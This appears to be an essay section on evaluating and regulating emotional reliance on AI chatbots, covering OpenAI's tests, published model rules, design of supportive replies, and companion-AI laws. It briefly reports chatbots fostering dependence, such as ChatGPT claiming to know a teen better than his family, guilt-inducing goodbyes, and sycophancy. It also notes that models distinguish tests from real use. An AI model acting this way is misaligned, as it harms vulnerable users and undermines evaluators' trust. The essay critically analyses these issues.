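OpenAI has published the most detailed record of testing for emotional reliance covered here, beginning in October 2025 with its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The addendum describes an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and introduces a test of whether ChatGPT's replies broke the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% for the August version to 97.6% for the October version.

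OpenAI built the test from difficult cases that its existing models had handled badly, and language models did the grading. Almost any change to a model will fix some of the cases the old one failed, so some improvement was likely even without much progress. Outside experts found a smaller difference in a separate comparison. According to The Decoder, they reviewed more than 1,800 replies on sensitive topics and judged that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than the older GPT-4o.

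By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users, who respond to what the model writes and try to draw it into breaking the rules over a long conversation. OpenAI reports that 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the emotional reliance test were acceptable, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, and describes the two as comparable. But the share of unacceptable replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one unacceptable reply in thirty would be about 28% for the older model and 70% for the newer one. Errors probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures, and the simulated users were much more difficult than ordinary ones. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users.

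Training now also addresses emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company trained the model to apply stricter limits with users under 18, including on emotional reliance, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. For users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 test of emotional reliance.

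Outside researchers have built tests too, including INTIMA, a public benchmark that Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite released in 2025. It tests a model with 368 messages of the kind people write to AI companions and sorts the replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. Anyone can use it to compare models from different companies, but it only covers replies to single messages, whereas OpenAI's simulated users can follow a conversation as it develops.

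All such tests may make models look somewhat better than they are. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model might keep an emotional distance from a simulated user but be less careful with a real one. Measuring real conversations helps. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that these measurements can show how common a problem is among actual users, while its prepared tests show how a model behaves in something closer to the worst case.

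OpenAI's scores measure whether replies follow its policies. The October 2025 and August 2026 results don't compare these scores with how users were sleeping, feeling or getting on with other people months later. INTIMA also classifies replies without following the people who receive them. A model could do well on both by adding a sentence about the value of friends, and neither would show whether that sentence led anyone to contact a friend.

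Researchers could check this by randomly assigning people to chatbot versions that score differently on a reliance test, then measuring their wellbeing after six months or a year. They could start with Kirk and colleagues' five versions, because the outcomes for the first month are already known. A good test should give worse scores to the versions that left people sadder about parting with the chatbot. The first-month results can't show whether the test predicts wellbeing, because the warmer and colder versions had made no detectable difference to wellbeing after four weeks.

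## How a supportive chatbot should behave, and what the law requires

OpenAI's reliance tests check replies against the company's own rules. OpenAI publishes many of these rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic's equivalent for Claude is called a constitution. Both companies have to decide what a chatbot should do when the reply a user would like best isn't the one that would help them most.

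### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand what people intend and value so they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who in the nurse's case could include her partner.

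The new Spec also addresses training for approval. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's criticism of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and also of one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as her decision. If the nurse asks for a resignation letter an hour after a patient's death, the chatbot could ask whether she wants to send it today, and then write it.

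In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) barred the model from any relationship that undermines a user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". This was a root-level rule, which neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models could override. The rule against lying ranked lower, so a developer could tell the model to hide which company's technology it ran on, but not to draw users away from their friends. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 version similar overall, but he regrets that OpenAI cut guidance on kindness and loving humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style.

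He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. Under the version Anthropic published in January 2026, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The standard of honesty is stricter than in OpenAI's 2025 rules and excludes even white lies. In Anthropic's example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. It could give the nurse the same answer about her patient.

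These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### When to comfort and when to challenge

For conversations about mental health, OpenAI told its models in 2025 to acknowledge the user's feelings, avoid unrealistic reassurance and not pretend to know what the user is going through. The models were to focus less on fixing the problem and more on helping people feel heard and explore their experience. Nils and Rimé's experiment suggests a weakness in this approach, because sympathy alone brought no lasting recovery. Exploring the experience also has to help the user, for example by giving them a new way to see what happened.

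Two examples in the 2025 Spec show how a model can combine comfort and challenge. In both, a user believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts, and the model should not agree with him. If he seems untroubled, the model should acknowledge the connection he has noticed, then ask whether there were times when he was thinking something and the newscasters didn't mention it. If he also says that the newscasters are stressing him, OpenAI marks the same reply as flawed because it overlooks his distress. A better reply starts with sympathy, explains that stress can play a part in such experiences, and suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts.

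The nurse isn't deluded, but the same order makes sense for her. On the first morning, the chatbot can comfort her and mention hindsight. When she asks for the fifth time whether the death was her fault, it could observe that its earlier answers haven't settled the question and ask what would. Under the 2026 Spec, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model shouldn't infer such a preference from what it thinks they want to hear. So if the nurse wants a morning without any challenge, she could ask the chatbot just to listen, and it could agree without telling her that she was right.

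Challenging a user can also do harm. When a user complains about her manager, the chatbot has only her account, so it has no better grounds for defending him than for condemning him. A woman who is afraid of her partner shouldn't have to argue with a chatbot that looks for the other side of every quarrel. Asking questions is usually safer than judging who is right, but a string of probing questions can also make the user feel disbelieved.

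### Pointing to other people without sending the user away

The 2025 Spec gives an example in which a user says he has let everyone down and might kill himself. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model replies that it isn't a therapist, encourages him to find one and gives a helpline number. That reply could easily sound like a refusal to talk to him. The acceptable reply responds to what he said before giving crisis numbers, and it suggests reaching out to a friend, relative or counsellor.

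OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly describes a chatbot that gives people space to process their feelings and guides them to friends, family or professionals "when appropriate". Shi and colleagues go further and propose that chatbots periodically prompt users to share the same concerns with someone else. They describe Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In messages the family quoted, the chatbot suggested that it knew him more deeply than his brother did. A chatbot should never compete with a user's family like this, even when the user is very lonely.

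Periodic prompts to talk to other people are harder to get right. The nurse would probably ignore the tenth suggestion to talk to her partner. Her colleague, who knows nobody in the city, might read "have you told a friend?" as a reminder that she has none. A more useful prompt for her might suggest the hospital's staff support service, or someone on the ward who was kind to her last week.

Liu and Ishfaq's interviewees wanted a chatbot that refers them to someone to help them prepare for the conversation by working out what they felt and how much to reveal. They also wanted something to take into the conversation, such as words for an experience or outside information that would help the other person recognise it. The nurse's chatbot could help her write a text to her partner: "Bad night, a patient died. Can we talk when you're home?" This kind of help has better evidence than prompts do,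 since people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go on to have it.

Liu and Ishfaq warn that chatbots may shift the work of a relationship onto the person who is already struggling. If the nurse's partner never listens, better wording may not help, and the chatbot shouldn't keep coaching the nurse as if her delivery were the problem.

### Whether to teach coping skills

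One scenario in Liu and Ishfaq's study involved a chatbot that teaches people to handle difficult emotions so that they need the chatbot less over time. They call the goal emotional self-efficacy, which means confidence in managing one's own feelings. The case for teaching these skills is plausible but not well established, since Kuta and colleagues found that a therapy chatbot had no significant advantage over ordinary ChatGPT.

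A breathing exercise offered in reply to "my patient died" can sound like a request to calm down and stop talking. The chatbot could offer the exercise once, after the user has told the story, and drop the subject if she declines. A day off would be a better time to practise. People who already cope well may just want company for ten minutes, and a chatbot that turned every conversation into a lesson would be tiresome.

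### How much to remember

Shi and colleagues want regulation to limit what a chatbot remembers from one emotionally supportive conversation to the next. They argue that memory builds familiarity and speeds up attachment. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial gives this proposal little support, because memory made little difference to most outcomes.

In the trial, a month of ordinary memory didn't seem to be the main cause of attachment, and talking about personal matters had much clearer effects. This doesn't show that memory is harmless, because the chatbot received summaries of short, scheduled conversations. One that recalled a year of secrets in detail might create a stronger bond, especially if it used them to suggest that nobody else knew the user so well.

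A strict cap would also have drawbacks. Without memory, the chatbot couldn't detect that the nurse was asking the same question for the fifth time. She would have to retell the story of the patient's death to get useful advice, which could bring the feeling back. The chatbot also couldn't remind her that she wanted to be in bed by ten, or that talking to her partner went well last time.

I would therefore limit how a chatbot uses its memories before limiting how many it keeps. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new Spec has a section on memories, earlier conversations and other context. Mowshowitz summarises the section's advice as using information about a person without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. Overgeneralising is a risk in emotional support. After the nurse has had a month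 of bad shifts, a chatbot might ask how she is holding up when she only wants a recipe, and start an emotional conversation she didn't intend to have.

### Breaks, reminders and goodbyes

OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025. We can't tell from the trials described so far whether such reminders work, because participants mostly had short sessions on a fixed schedule. Still, a suggestion to sleep could give the nurse a stopping point, as running out of cash did for gamblers.

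An interruption at the wrong moment could be cruel or dangerous. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI told its models never to change or quit a conversation about mental health. That is a good rule for someone in crisis. But at half past nine, the nurse is exhausted and going over the same two hours again. The chatbot could say that the question will still be there after she has slept, and let her decide whether to stop. If she had set a finishing time on a day off, the suggestion would be less paternalistic, because the chatbot would be reminding her of her own plan.

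Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are more contentious. They protect people who have been misled, but most people who open a companion app already know the chatbot isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that mandatory reminders may harm isolated users. Part of a chatbot's appeal is that it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, so reminders may not discourage them from confiding in it and may instead make them more aware that no human is listening.

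A commenter in *AI craziness mitigation efforts* raises a related objection, that an instruction for Claude to be especially careful not to let users become emotionally attached or dependent could be bad for users who have no other relationships. The objection has some force, but a chatbot can avoid encouraging attachment without being distant. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, describes the goal of a default personality that is warm but doesn't seek emotional bonds or imply an inner life. The chatbot would have no invented past and no fear of death. It could tell the nurse that the night sounded awful without claiming to have worried about her all day.

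Shi and colleagues propose two notices. When people sign up, the company would explain that conversations may become emotional and may change whom they prefer to confide in. The chatbot would also tell them when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. The first notice seems sensible, though many people will skip it. The second could feel like a rejection if it appeared just after the nurse first mentioned her patient, so it might be better to show it after the conversation ends.

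A chatbot should keep goodbyes simple. It can wish the user a good night's sleep without the guilt or teasing hints that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. It needn't be curt, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were more likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version.

Ending the whole relationship is harder, because a chatbot relationship has no natural endpoint like a child leaving home or a colleague changing jobs. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilty about leaving their companions idle or deleting them. Designing a companion to die could distress users, as it did children whose Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved out. A companion for the nurse's colleague could likewise treat it as good news if she writes less often, because she may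 have found people to spend her evenings with.

### When the company changes the chatbot

Sometimes the company ends a user's relationship with a chatbot. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from forums for Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after two updates. The first was Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy. The second was OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic.

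| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mentions of mental health included terms such as "depressed" and "can't cope", which are not diagnoses. People who post in such forums are more likely to be heavy users, and those with no complaint may not post. Negative posts can also come from customers annoyed about losing a feature. The study is good evidence that some users experience an update as a loss, but it can't show how many do.

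OpenAI announced its update in advance, while Replika's was abrupt, and negative posts rose less on the ChatGPT forum. The warning may have helped, but the difference could also be because Replika is designed for intimacy and ChatGPT isn't.

De Freitas says attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and isn't a problem in itself, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to what the company does. A company that has encouraged the attachment, or profited from it, therefore owes users some care when it changes the chatbot. At a minimum, it should tell them in advance what will change and when, let them export their conversations, and explain that the change is not a judgement on them. People who had used the chatbot in a crisis might also need a way to reach human support. Where it is safe, keeping both versions available for a few weeks would let users adjust.

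OpenAI doesn't owe users who are attached to an older model permanent access to it. GPT-5's reduced sycophancy may have corrected a fault that people liked. If attached users could veto such corrections, a company could never fix a chatbot that had made people dependent on it. Because every product eventually changes, and changing a chatbot can harm attached users, companies also have reason to be careful about letting that attachment form.

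### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's law on AI companions are in force. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table lists the main provisions on emotional use in all three.

| | Telling users it is an AI | Breaks | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | When a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | Reminder at least every three hours for known minors | A protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and limits on sexual content for minors |
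| New York, from November 2025 | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and at least every three hours in a long one | None beyond that notice | A protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Prominent notice, with further reminders if a user shows signs of dependence | Reminder after two hours of continuous use | Assessing users' emotions and dependence, and giving notice before withdrawing functions |

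The American laws apply less clearly to the nurse's chatbot than to Replika. California's definition depends largely on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across interactions, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant with memory could plausibly fall under it. Shi and colleagues call the definition reasonably broad but want the law to state unambiguously that it includes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, so the maker of a general assistant can more easily argue that its product is exempt. This focus on design doesn't match how people use these products, since many start by asking for help with an email and end up talking about their feelings.

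Both American laws also deal mainly with single conversations. If the nurse types for ninety minutes after each of three shifts a week, she will spend 234 hours a year with the chatbot without ever reaching the three-hour mark. In New York, a covered chatbot would tell her each day that it isn't human, which she already knows. The notice would be the same whether she was sleeping well and seeing friends or had cancelled every dinner since March. The suicide protocols could save lives, but they wouldn't cover a gradual withdrawal from friends.

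The Chinese draft came closer to addressing a pattern of use. It barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction or encourage dependence, and required them to intervene when users showed extreme emotions or addiction. The final text could drop or soften any of these terms. To comply, a company would have to monitor users' emotional states closely, and it would wrongly flag many users if it relied on their messages alone.

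Shi and colleagues suggest looking for long-term harm without judging each user, by requiring large platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is correlated with loneliness and less human contact. It would be hard to tell from such an audit whether chatbot use causes loneliness, because lonely people use chatbots more in the first place. A regulator could learn more by requiring companies to test major changes on randomly chosen, consenting users and report six months later how often those users were seeing their friends.
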